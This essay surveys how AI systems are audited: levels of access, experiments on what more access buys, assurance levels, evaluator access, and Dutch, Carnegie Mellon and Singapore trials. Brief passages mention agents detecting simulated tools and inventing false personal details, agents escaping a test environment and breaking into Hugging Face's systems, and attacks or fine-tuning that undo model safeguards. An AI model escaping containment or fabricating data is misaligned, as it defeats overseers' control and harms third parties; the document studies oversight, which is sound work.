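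Making a test more repeatable can make it less valid. An auditor can turn off the randomness in a language model so that it gives nearly the same answer every time. But if the company leaves it on for customers, the auditor is testing a system that no customer uses. Suppose the model reveals another customer's address in one of every 50 answers to a certain question. With the randomness off, the auditor will probably see a harmless answer on every try.

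*From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI models score websites for redundancy. The researchers fixed the procedure, saved all the evidence and set conditions that a score had to meet before they would release it. The models often gave stable scores, but these failed other checks, so the researchers withheld them as measurements of website quality. The saved records let anyone see which checks had failed. Another auditor needs a fixed procedure and good records to repeat the work, but the researchers point out that these don't make the model correct or unbiased.

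Simulated tests raise a similar problem. In the agent exercise, the tools only simulated sending money or submitting forms, and some agents detected this. One created false personal details for an application as instructed, while advising people to use such simulations responsibly. Even if testers repeat the test many times, its behaviour may not show what it would do with real tools.

The Canadian institute found a less obvious case in the agents' Farsi results. Both models were less safe in Farsi than in English overall, but they did better in Farsi when an ordinary task contained a hidden malicious instruction. Auditors who looked only at those pass rates could have agreed that the models resisted such attacks better in Farsi. The institute read the records and concluded that the models were worse at carrying out the harmful instructions in Farsi. It expected them to become less safe in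 Farsi as they got better at the language.

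## How much access does an auditor need?

The Canadian institute could explain the agents' odd Farsi results because it had records of what the agents did as well as their pass rates. Many outside auditors get only the outputs.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access: black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box. Grey-box access reveals some internal information, such as the probability that a language model gives each possible next word. White-box access, as they define it, also lets the auditor retrain the system. Outside-the-box access covers how people built and use the system, including training data, source code, documents and the developer's own test results. Brundage and colleagues also list interviews with staff.

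| Access | Benefits tree | Face gate | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The route for every combination of answers | Error rates at the current threshold | How often a sample of answers is wrong |
| Grey-box | Which question decided each case | Similarity scores, and so error rates at other thresholds | Word probabilities, reasoning records |
| White-box | The questions and income limits themselves | Which small changes to an image fool the software | Whether retraining revives abilities that the developer tried to remove |
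| Outside-the-box | The rule behind each question, and who approved each change | Whose photographs the supplier trained on | Where the training data came from, and which faults staff knew about |

Black-box access is enough to establish everything the benefits tree does, because the auditor can try all 1,024 combinations of answers. Reading the questions only makes it quicker to find the cause of an error. The auditor still needs the benefit rules to know which routes are right, and the change log to know whether anyone has edited the tree since the test.

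At the face gate, similarity scores can show an auditor risks that aren't visible from "open" and "shut" alone. Suppose the gate admits 5 of 10,000 strangers at a threshold of 0.80, and another 45 score between 0.78 and 0.80. If a manager lowers the threshold to 0.78 to shorten the queue, the gate will admit ten times as many strangers. An auditor with black-box access can still run some stress tests. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of adding a specified amount of noise to test images and measuring whether an image classifier stays accurate. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which pixel changes would raise a stranger's score fastest, instead of guessing.

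Seeing word probabilities can greatly reduce the testing needed to audit the language model. Suppose the model gives the wrong refund period in 1% of its answers to a question. An auditor who sees only the answers needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance of catching the error. If the model's software shows that "14 days" has a 1% probability where "30 days" is correct, one try is enough. Reasoning records, the notes some models write before they answer, may show that the model consulted an old policy, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations of their answers did not match how they had reached them.

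The labels for kinds of access are not standard. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access as the logs, instructions and documents that a company holds when it uses another company's model, as the customer-service company does. An audit report should therefore name the kind of access and list what the auditor saw.

### The case for black-box access as the minimum

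Cen and Alur compare what an auditor could learn from the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its learned parameters, and the trained model itself. Developers can use the same data, procedure or structure to produce many models, which may differ in accuracy and fairness. Only access to the trained model therefore provides evidence about the system that people will use.

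Auditors can still use the other materials to come up with useful questions. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the training procedure could have asked Facebook to justify the weight, but could not have worked out from the procedure what any user would see.

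Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, the weakest form of access to a trained model. It reveals little about trade secrets, and it lets auditors try situations that have not yet arisen. It also suits standard procedures, because the auditor doesn't need to know how the system works. If the supplier replaces the face gate's software with a completely different design, the auditor can rerun the same test, as long as the gate still takes in a photograph and opens or stays shut.

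"Designing a Tested Audit Framework for Many Kinds of Algorithm" does not claim that black-box access is always enough. Such access cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and it may not explain why a system refused a particular person. When the paper applies its hypothesis-test approach to New York's law on hiring tools, it finds no clear need for more than black-box access, because the law is about selection rates. The auditor would still need to know what kinds of applicants the tool assesses.

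### The case against relying on it

Casper and colleagues object mainly that a finite number of questions cannot cover everything people might type into a language model. Black-box testing can prove that a fault exists by producing an example, but it can prove that a fault is absent only when the auditor can try every input, as with the benefits tree.

They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a classifier to detect from the model's internal calculations whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander, because its calculations don't seem to encode the difference.

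White-box access also allows stronger attacks. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 using models with public parameters, then tried them on the closed models. Auditors can also retrain a model to look for dormant abilities. In several studies, training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. An auditor who only asks the model questions would miss that risk, which matters if customers can retrain the model or someone steals it.

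Black-box access also hides which part of a system produced a result. If the customer-service system refuses to reveal an address, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked its answer. The distinction matters if the company later changes the filter.

Both papers treat black-box testing as useful but not always sufficient. They differ over what a normal audit should include. Cen and Alur want a procedure that auditors can easily repeat on many systems, and they doubt that such a procedure can be tailored to each system's inner workings. Casper and colleagues want auditors to find rare and hidden failures, even if that takes methods specific to one model. Cen and Alur have the better case for a criterion such as "The gate refuses each group at most 1.5% of the time", while Casper and colleagues have the better case for one such as "The model never helps with a cyberattack".

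### Measuring what more access buys

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) later tested the question in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each network's size, how much of the audited model it could access, and how many queries it could make.

The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups in a model's average predictions, using 1,650 small models that the researchers had trained. More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditing networks. This makes sense because the gap can be calculated from the model's outputs, so the auditor mostly needs enough of them.

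In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the auditing networks from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). Networks that saw only the final prediction stayed at about 0.5, however much data they had. With access to all the internal calculations, the average rose to roughly 0.7. Cen and Alur argued in 2024 that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how an AI system behaves in practice, whereas people in a hiring audit can misreport their preferences. The experiment shows that this guarantee holds only if the company passes on the system's real answers.

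The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one layer of internal calculations raised the score by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditing network with access to one layer and 100 examples scored 0.92, while one with 3,000 examples and no internal access scored 0.90. But the models had been told to tell these lies. On other kinds of lie, the average score of the networks with the most data and access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds more access made the results worse.

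The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs and artificial data, so the figures won't transfer to a real gate or chatbot, but the pattern is still useful to someone negotiating an audit. An auditor who wants to compare refusal rates at the face gate should ask for more entries before the supplier's code. If the auditor suspects the supplier of doctoring results, they need internal access or a test that the supplier can't recognise, such as sending volunteers through the gate on an ordinary morning.

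### What partial code revealed about X

Auditors rarely see source code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 studies of algorithm audits, only one of which inspected code directly. Bekavac and Mayer could inspect code themselves because the social media platform X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the software that chooses posts for its users, first in 2023 and again in a major 2025 update.

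The published code has about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer started where the software assembles a user's timeline and traced each decision back to the data and components behind it. They checked that the current timeline uses each piece of code, then sorted the components into four classes.

| Class | What the auditor can see | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | Posts older than 48 hours are dropped before ranking |
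| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the settings in use | A factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| Interface only | That the software calls another service, but not how the service works | Labels such as "spam" from Grok, X's language model |
| Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes to users |

The code showed which mechanisms exist. In 2023 it multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which anyone can buy, by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for others. The 2025 timeline no longer uses those multipliers, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status. The code also contains a Grok label for each post's political leaning. The label doesn't affect recommendations, according to a comment in the code, and nothing in the published ranking code uses it. The software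 can log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it showed each viewer, but this is off by default.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, where working code depends on something that X did not publish. They therefore could not determine how much a checkmark counts in ranking, how Grok's labels affect which posts X removes, or which kinds of engagement X rewards. The last question depends on 30 weights, which are all zero in the published code, and X sets the real values elsewhere. Other published numbers may also differ from those in the live service. For example, the code multiplies the score of a reply from an account the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75 twice, leaving 56% of it, but X can override both factors.

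Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to missing settings in old code files that the current timeline never uses. If they hadn't checked whether the files were in use, they would have reported these references as further dead ends.

X may also run different code from what it published, and in January 2026 it released a rewritten version that Bekavac and Mayer did not examine. Their audit is most useful for identifying exactly what to request. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can ask large platforms for non-public data, which may include code. They could ask X for the weights in use, Grok's instructions and the definitions of its labels. They could also combine the code with tests of outputs. One such test used fake accounts and found a right-leaning bias in the default timelines of new users. The code could help researchers find which component causes this bias.

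### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that build the most capable models. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Access | Effort | Example of a permitted conclusion | Deception by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with reasoning records and filters that the auditor can switch off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Auditor largely accepts the company's statements and cannot detect deliberate concealment |
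| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, interviews across departments | Months; $1 million or more | Auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Auditor can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but assumes no active deception |
| AAL-3, high | Full white-box access, training data, internal messages about safety, authority to examine anything | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Auditor can detect most concealment, but not tampering with the monitoring or collusion between several parties |
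| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Auditor assumes that a well-funded company will try to cheat; only entirely new methods should escape |

Suppose the face gate's supplier sends the auditor a specially tuned version of the software. At the lowest level, the auditor would test it and accept the supplier's word that every building has the same version. At AAL-2, the auditor would check that the tested version matches the one in use. At AAL-3, the auditor would keep checking for years, and at AAL-4 the auditor would also consider whether the supplier had tampered with the gate's hardware or the checking software.

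Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible during 2027 if investment began soon. Nobody has therefore tried either of these upper levels. Several of these researchers also work for organisations that evaluate AI, which would gain business if companies adopted the levels.

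Even the cheapest level would cost far more than a benefits office could justify for ten questions. But its auditor could borrow the idea of stating which facts they checked and which came from the office.

### What outside evaluators get

Brundage and colleagues also surveyed how outsiders assessed the leading companies' models up to December 2025, relying on their own experience where they found no published source. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few could query models before release, but rarely more than a few weeks ahead. Government institutes in the US and UK and the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research had deeper access in some tests. Evaluators rarely, if ever, saw training data or a model's internal calculations.

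Black-box access itself was often poor. Companies limited how many queries evaluators could send, updated models in the middle of a test, or switched to weaker versions without notice when their servers were busy. They often declined to promise not to train on the evaluators' questions, and such training would spoil the questions for later tests. Auditors of more ordinary systems also struggle to get information. Dutch auditors, for example, found that suppliers' records were missing.

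Outside investigators still had limited access after a serious incident in 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

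Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements provided less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

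Closer access can make evaluators more dependent on the company. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators to control what they publish, take no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose what access they had.

### Why developers limit access, and how auditors could work around it

Developers have commercial and security reasons to limit access. A training procedure may be a company's most valuable secret, and Anthropic counts details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive. A thief who copied a model's parameters could run it without safeguards. Even black-box access carries some risk, as Goyal and colleagues note, because researchers have used ordinary queries to extract training data and to work out a model's characteristics.

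Access is also harder to justify when the data is personal. The benefits office holds records of families' incomes and disabilities, and the face gate's owner holds employees' photographs. EU data protection law requires any use of such data to be necessary and proportionate, so an auditor may have to explain why a smaller sample or records without names would not be enough.

Most proposed arrangements let auditors examine sensitive material without taking it away. Casper and colleagues suggest software that would let an auditor run white-box tests while the model's parameters stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock model with mock data. Designing such software is hard because a series of harmless-looking results may let someone reconstruct the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the model and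 the evaluator's questions, but only on small models that were not in public use.

Auditors can also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements, professional penalties and rules on conflicts of interest would discourage leaks. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Brundage and colleagues add that the developer should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then tune its next model to pass them.

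If a company still refuses internal access, Goyal and colleagues suggest bargaining for more queries or computing power instead. This would work for comparing error rates but would not have helped in their manipulation test. When a company has no good reason for refusing, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can when a client withholds evidence.

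## What happened when general frameworks were tried on real systems?

Few general frameworks have a public record of use. The 2025 review cited by Kim and colleagues, some of whom also wrote it, found no evidence of usability or effectiveness in about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI. The reviewers looked for evidence in the tools themselves, so some makers may have published tests elsewhere.

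The Dutch national audit office, Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, and a foundation set up by a Singapore government agency all worked on systems in real organisations, and they provide more evidence than the designers of SMACTR and the criterion audit.

### The Dutch framework

In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the country's central government, presented a framework for everything from simple decision rules to machine learning. The Court had first asked ministries for their most important algorithms that predict events or recommend actions. They listed 86, of which 29 made decisions automatically. No more than a tenth were technically sophisticated. Nearly all the officials who replied wanted one set of guidelines for the whole government, but officials at three ministries said that generic standards would not work.

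The framework consists of 63 questions in four parts, each paired with the risk it addresses.

| Part | Questions | Main sources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | 8 | COBIT, a standard for managing IT | Has the organisation assigned roles and responsibilities? |
| Model and data | 24 | Scientific literature, machine-learning practice | Are the data representative of the cases the algorithm will handle? |
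| Privacy | 15 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation | Has the organisation assessed the effects on data protection? |
| IT general controls | 16 | ISO/IEC 27002 and the Dutch government's security rules | Does the organisation update access rights when someone leaves? |

Ethics is a fifth perspective but has no questions of its own. The Court took most of its ethical principles from European Commission reports and grouped them under human autonomy, preventing damage, fairness, and explainability and transparency. It then marked which questions from the other four perspectives relate to each principle. For example, the question about representative data relates to fairness.

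Before using the 63 questions, the auditor answers seven general ones, such as whether the algorithm learns from data and whether it acts without human involvement. The answers help decide which of the 63 apply. For example, a question about training settings doesn't apply to a decision tree for benefits that officials wrote by hand.

Of the framework's 63 questions, 31 are about privacy or IT controls, which matter for nearly any government computer system. This helps explain how the framework can cover such different algorithms. Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues report in *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* that the part on models and data was the hardest to develop, because most of the technical innovation falls there. The general wording also leaves the most to the auditor's judgement in this part. For example, one question is whether the organisation has safeguards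 against bias in the model, but the framework sets no measure of bias and no limit on it.

### The trial on three algorithms

The Court tried the framework on three algorithms in daily use. One was a decision tree that recommended which applications from citizens needed extra checks. Another helped inspectors find objects that did not meet legal standards. The third was a face recognition system that controlled access to a site or building. The first closely resembles the benefits tree and the third closely resembles the face gate, but none of the three was a language model.

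The Netherlands Court of Audit reported general findings instead of a verdict on each of the three algorithms, because the aim was to test and improve the framework. All three more or less fully met the privacy requirements, though citizens could not easily find out how the algorithms used their data. One algorithm had years of records explaining its basic principles, while the documents for another left them unclear. For all three, the organisations involved needed to clarify who was responsible for what.

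The biggest gap was in IT controls. The owners of two of the three algorithms could not provide enough evidence about matters such as access rights and back-ups. They had handed management of these algorithms to other organisations and assumed those organisations had proper controls. The ministry that managed its own algorithm could provide documents for every part of the framework, although the auditors had to explain what they needed.

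Another problem was that two parts of the framework conflicted. To comply with privacy law, one organisation did not keep the data its algorithm had used. An outside company had checked the data before the algorithm ran, but the Court's auditors could not check them afterwards, so they could not establish whether the algorithm was fair. An organisation in this position could calculate error rates for each group before it deletes the data, and keep the totals. The auditor would then have some evidence, but would still have to trust the calculation.

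The Court concluded that the risks were "fairly generic" and that the government could use one set of criteria, despite doubts at three ministries. The trial shows that the same auditors could apply most of the same questions to three different technologies. It is weaker evidence that the questions were the right ones, because the Court designed the framework itself and tested it on only three cases. The ministries' doubts are also partly justified, since someone still has to choose how to measure bias for each system.

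### Nine algorithms, six failures

In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit used the framework to judge whether nine algorithms met its basic requirements. It chose algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on citizens or businesses, and seemed most likely to have problems. Three met all the requirements and six did not.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Kind | Result |
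|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide whether someone is medically fit to drive | Decision tree | Met all requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Data exchange | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments they should check | Data exchange | Met all requirements |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses claims for Covid-19 business support | Risk model | Failed: IT controls |
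| Benefits department of the tax administration | Assesses claims for housing benefit | Decision tree | Failed: IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses claims for state pensions | Decision tree | Failed: IT controls |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Search function | Failed on several counts, including unclear responsibilities after outsourcing |
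| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Image recognition | Failed on several counts, including no independent check that the algorithm worked |
| Police | Predicts where and when incidents are likely | Learning algorithm | Failed on several counts, including no check for bias |

Simple algorithms failed as well as complex ones. *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), the Court's full report, classes seven of the nine algorithms as technically simple. Four of those seven failed, as did both complex ones. The most common fault was also an ordinary one, in that six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. These were presumably the six that failed, since controlling access is one of the requirements.

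The Covid-19 support scheme shows why it matters who can change even a simple algorithm. The algorithm compared a company's claim with other government data, such as tax returns. It approved low-risk claims automatically, and the money arrived within five days. High-risk claims went to an official. If the agency doesn't know who can change the algorithm, it can't rule out that someone has altered the rules to let a false claim through.

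In *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, who both work at the Court, explain how it reaches its verdicts. The auditors read the organisation's documents, interview staff and rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then rate the remaining risk as low, medium or high. The risk from an ineffective control starts as high, but auditors may lower it if the context or another safeguard reduces the risk. According to the interior ministry's reply, *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022), the remaining risk in the 2022 audit was low for the three algorithms that passed and medium to high for the other six.

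The auditors rely on documents and interviews, so this is mainly a process audit. The driver testing office's pass shows that it had its controls in order, but not how often its algorithm misjudged a driver's health. The police failed because they had not checked for bias, but the Court did not establish that their predictions were biased. The Court deliberately picked risky cases, so the six failures out of nine can't be used to estimate how common such problems are across the government.

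The minister responsible for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The Netherlands Court of Audit found the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because it seemed at odds with that promise. The Court also warned that switching an algorithm off can do harm. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using a different algorithm, which assessed applications for personal care budgets, officials had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

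### Deciding which systems to audit

An audit office can examine only a few algorithms a year, so it needs to know which ones carry the most risk. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used. They reported 433 systems, including 167 experiments and 141 that they had stopped using. The public register of algorithms listed only 5% of the systems, or about 22.

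The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. They classed most systems as "minimal risk", and the Court concluded that they had an incentive to choose a low category, because high-risk systems will have to meet extra conditions under the EU's AI Act. Canadian departments have a similar incentive when they fill in their impact questionnaire. If an audit office uses such classifications to choose its cases, it may never audit the systems that most need it.

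The organisations also did not know whether 35% of the systems in use were meeting expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals in advance. An auditor would struggle to assess a system without goals, however good the framework, because there would be nothing to compare the results with.

The Court has audited algorithms every year since 2022. Its staff still adapt the framework to each system, and van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen report that there is no standard way to deal with bias or choose a model. They expect the AI Act to require changes to the framework, but the English spreadsheet on the Court's website, *Audit framework for algorithms*, still dates from January 2021. The government has built its own collection of requirements, the Algoritmekader, and told the lower house of parliament that it would add the AI Act's rules by early 2025. The Court could borrow from that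 collection, but would have to check that the government had not left out requirements it found inconvenient.

### The Carnegie Mellon framework

In Kim and colleagues' framework, the assessor first draws up a responsibility matrix, with a row for each group involved, from leaders to the people the system affects, and a column for each part of development. Each cell records how much responsibility that group had for that part. For the face gate, the building's manager might have had a large role in deciding whether to buy it and none in training the model.

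The assessor uses this matrix to decide what to ask each person in an interview. The questions cover what the person thought their role required at each stage, how they met those responsibilities, and who is accountable when something goes wrong. The assessor also collects evidence such as data, code, models and documents.

Next, the assessor rates the process and the outcome separately on a maturity matrix, a table that describes four levels of practice: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. For example, a team at the lagging level has no working monitoring system. At the basic level, its monitoring has gaps, such as no plan for who will update the model. An intermediate team has assigned such roles and tracks data and outputs. An industry-leading team also has automatic alerts and regularly interviews users and people affected by the system.

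The final report gives one of four grades to each stage and to the whole system:

| Grade | Meaning | When a stage receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not enough access to judge | The assessor cannot rate at least one item |
| 2 | Below basic expectations | At least one item is lagging |
| 3 | Meets basic expectations, but not best practice | The lowest item is basic |
| 4 | Meets best practice | Every item is intermediate or better |

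The whole system receives the grade of its worst stage. This prevents an organisation from making up for a dangerous weakness with good paperwork elsewhere, but it also means that a system with one lagging item gets the same grade as a system that is lagging in everything.

The rule also magnifies small mistakes by assessors. Suppose an assessment involves 60 ratings, none of which should be "lagging", and an assessor has a 2% chance of wrongly giving that rating to each item. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

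1 − 0.98^60 = 70%

so the system would probably receive grade 2 when it deserved a 3 or 4. Two assessors who agreed on nearly every item could easily give different grades.

### Two pilots and six experts

Two members of the research team tried the framework on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private company's tool for adding standard tags to business documents, a project the company had already shut down. The researchers interviewed four employees, who between them had led, designed, developed and deployed the tool.

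The project's leader said the company had wanted to show that it was doing something with AI. It had little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. A designer said the team had built something "that no one was asking for", because it had not adequately consulted the employees who were supposed to use the tool. Kim and colleagues argue that an assessment before development began would have reduced the cost of this failure.

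The other system was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The researchers interviewed seven people, including three who would use the system. One of these users wanted to know how the model affected people seeking housing but had no way to find out. The same user doubted whether people in need of housing would understand the interview questions, and the researchers did not interview any such people. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and interviewees struggled to answer questions about decisions made long before.

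The housing pilot is the better test of the two because it came after the researchers had revised their questions. They had designed the maturity matrix using interviews from the document-tagging project, then applied the matrix to the same project and used the results to make those revisions. This is a sensible way to develop a framework, but it resembles testing a model on its training data.

Both pilots examined work already done, and the researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so they could judge what people said about the process but could not check the outcomes. Under the framework's rules, an assessor who cannot rate the outcomes has to give grade 1, so neither pilot could have tested the higher grades properly. At least one interviewee already knew about each problem the researchers found. Raising known problems is useful, especially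 if managers have ignored them, but it doesn't show that the framework would find a fault that nobody had noticed.

The researchers also interviewed six experts, three from financial services, two from a car company and one from a non-profit. They found the experts through professional contacts and gave each a ten-minute presentation of the framework. Most thought it was comprehensive, and they expected experienced assessors to learn it easily. But none had used it, so their opinions are weaker evidence of ease of use than the pilots.

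Their criticisms are more informative. One expert found the framework too high-level, and another thought it less applicable to general-purpose AI. Three experts suggested changes for companies that use another firm's model, such as adding a role for the people who integrate it or skipping some stages. The customer-service company, which rents its model, would need such changes. Some experts expected assessors to reach different judgements. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment.

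### Singapore's pilot

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested more systems, but all were applications built on language models. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the foundation brought together 16 testing firms and 17 organisations that used or sold the applications. Fifteen of the firms ran tests and one gave advice. Nine applications were in full use, seven were in limited use and one was still in testing.

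The rules required an outside firm to test the whole application, and excluded checks on whether the organisation had followed a process. The pilot therefore consisted of technology audits, or at least their testing part, whereas the Dutch audits and the Carnegie Mellon pilots mostly examined processes. Each organisation named the risks that mattered most to it, and then chose tests with its testing firm. The foundation did not give the firms a fixed list of criteria. Here are eight of the 17 applications.

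| Application | Organisation | Tester | Risk | Test or measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of job candidates | MIND Interview | Fairly | Unfair bias | Impact ratios by sex, race and both together |
| Emails to wealthy bank clients | Standard Chartered | PwC | Inaccurate or inconsistent drafts | Rate of invented or contradictory statements, similarity of drafts from the same input |
| Anti-money-laundering assistant | Tookitaki | Resaro | Inaccuracy | Whether names, dates and amounts were present and correct |
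| Health chatbot | Synapxe | AIDX | Unsafe advice | Score for blocking requests that broke its policy |
| Airport chatbot | Changi Airport | Guardrails AI, PRISM Eval | Refusing proper questions | Share of refused questions that it should have answered |
| Investment research assistant | Unique | QuantPi | Irrelevant search results | Whether the search found the right passages |
| Summaries of medical reports | Changi General Hospital | SoftServe | Wrong facts or follow-up advice | Tests on historical data |
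| Assistant for rewriting code | NCS | Parasoft | Poor or insecure code | Comparison with NCS's own coding standards |

Test data carried over least from one application to another. Standard benchmarks were useful for general risks such as offensive content, and AIDX used them on both the health chatbot and a company's document search tool. But they could not test whether an application gave correct answers from its owner's documents. To test a road safety chatbot, the firm Verify AI had a language model write questions based on the document the chatbot was supposed to use, and those questions would be useless for testing the airport chatbot.

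The acceptable error rate also differed between systems. An invented fact in a medical summary could harm a patient, while the same kind of error in an internal help tool might waste a few minutes. The direction of the error can matter too. A health chatbot that refuses too few requests may give dangerous advice, but the airport wanted to know whether its chatbot refused too many.

Grading methods transferred more easily. Most testing teams used both human reviewers and language models to grade answers, across applications as different as candidate screening and medical summaries. The AI Verify Foundation concluded that people must check the models' grades, and recommended testing intermediate steps. For example, if the investment assistant gives a wrong answer, testing its search results can show whether it retrieved the wrong passage or misinterpreted the right one.

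The foundation did not ask to see the test results, which probably made companies more willing to take part. As a result, its report can't show how many faults the testers found or whether the owners fixed them. The pilot provides evidence that testers could design tests for many different uses, but much less evidence about how good those tests were.

The work has continued in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which the OECD describes as an ongoing programme that began on 7 July 2025. Singapore also drafted a voluntary testing guide. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next*, the version first issued for comment covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. The list did not include unfair bias, the main concern for the candidate-screening tool.

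*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which NIST tried the opposite approach. Five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST evaluated using three scenarios of its own, including planning meals and avoiding television spoilers. Shared scenarios make it easier to compare applications, but a good score for planning meals is little evidence of how the same software would answer questions about refunds.

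### What the trials measured

The Dutch, Carnegie Mellon and Singapore projects each produced some evidence that people could use its framework or approach. They differ much more in what else they tested.

| | Ease of use | Finding problems | Agreement between auditors | Later improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch trial, 2021 | The Court's auditors applied the framework to three technologies | Missing IT evidence and unclear responsibilities | Not measured | Not measured |
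| Dutch audits from 2022 | Repeated use by the Court | Six of the first nine algorithms failed | No published measurement | Staff report improvements, without a comparison group |
| Carnegie Mellon | Two researchers used it, six experts gave opinions | Problems in both systems, from interviews only | Not measured | Not measured |
| Singapore | Fifteen firms tested 17 applications | Results not published | Not measured | Not measured |

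The Dutch audits provide the strongest evidence that a general framework can find problems. The Court examined systems in use, named those that failed and published the reasons. The audits also provide the only evidence of later improvement. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen report that organisations gave privacy a higher priority after audits and made "significant leaps" in documenting how they use data. But both work for the Court, and some organisations might have improved anyway as public concern about algorithms grew. In 2022 the Court also had to repeat two recommendations from 2021, on agreements with suppliers and on IT controls. It could measure improvement more convincingly by auditing the six failed algorithms again and publishing the old and new scores together.

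None of the projects measured whether different auditors would reach the same result. Two of the Carnegie Mellon researchers separately identified themes in three interview transcripts and found substantial agreement, but they didn't compare the grades they would give a system. In Singapore, two firms tested the airport chatbot, but they used different methods and the foundation didn't compare their findings. The Court could test this cheaply by giving two teams the same documents and interview records and having them rate the controls separately.

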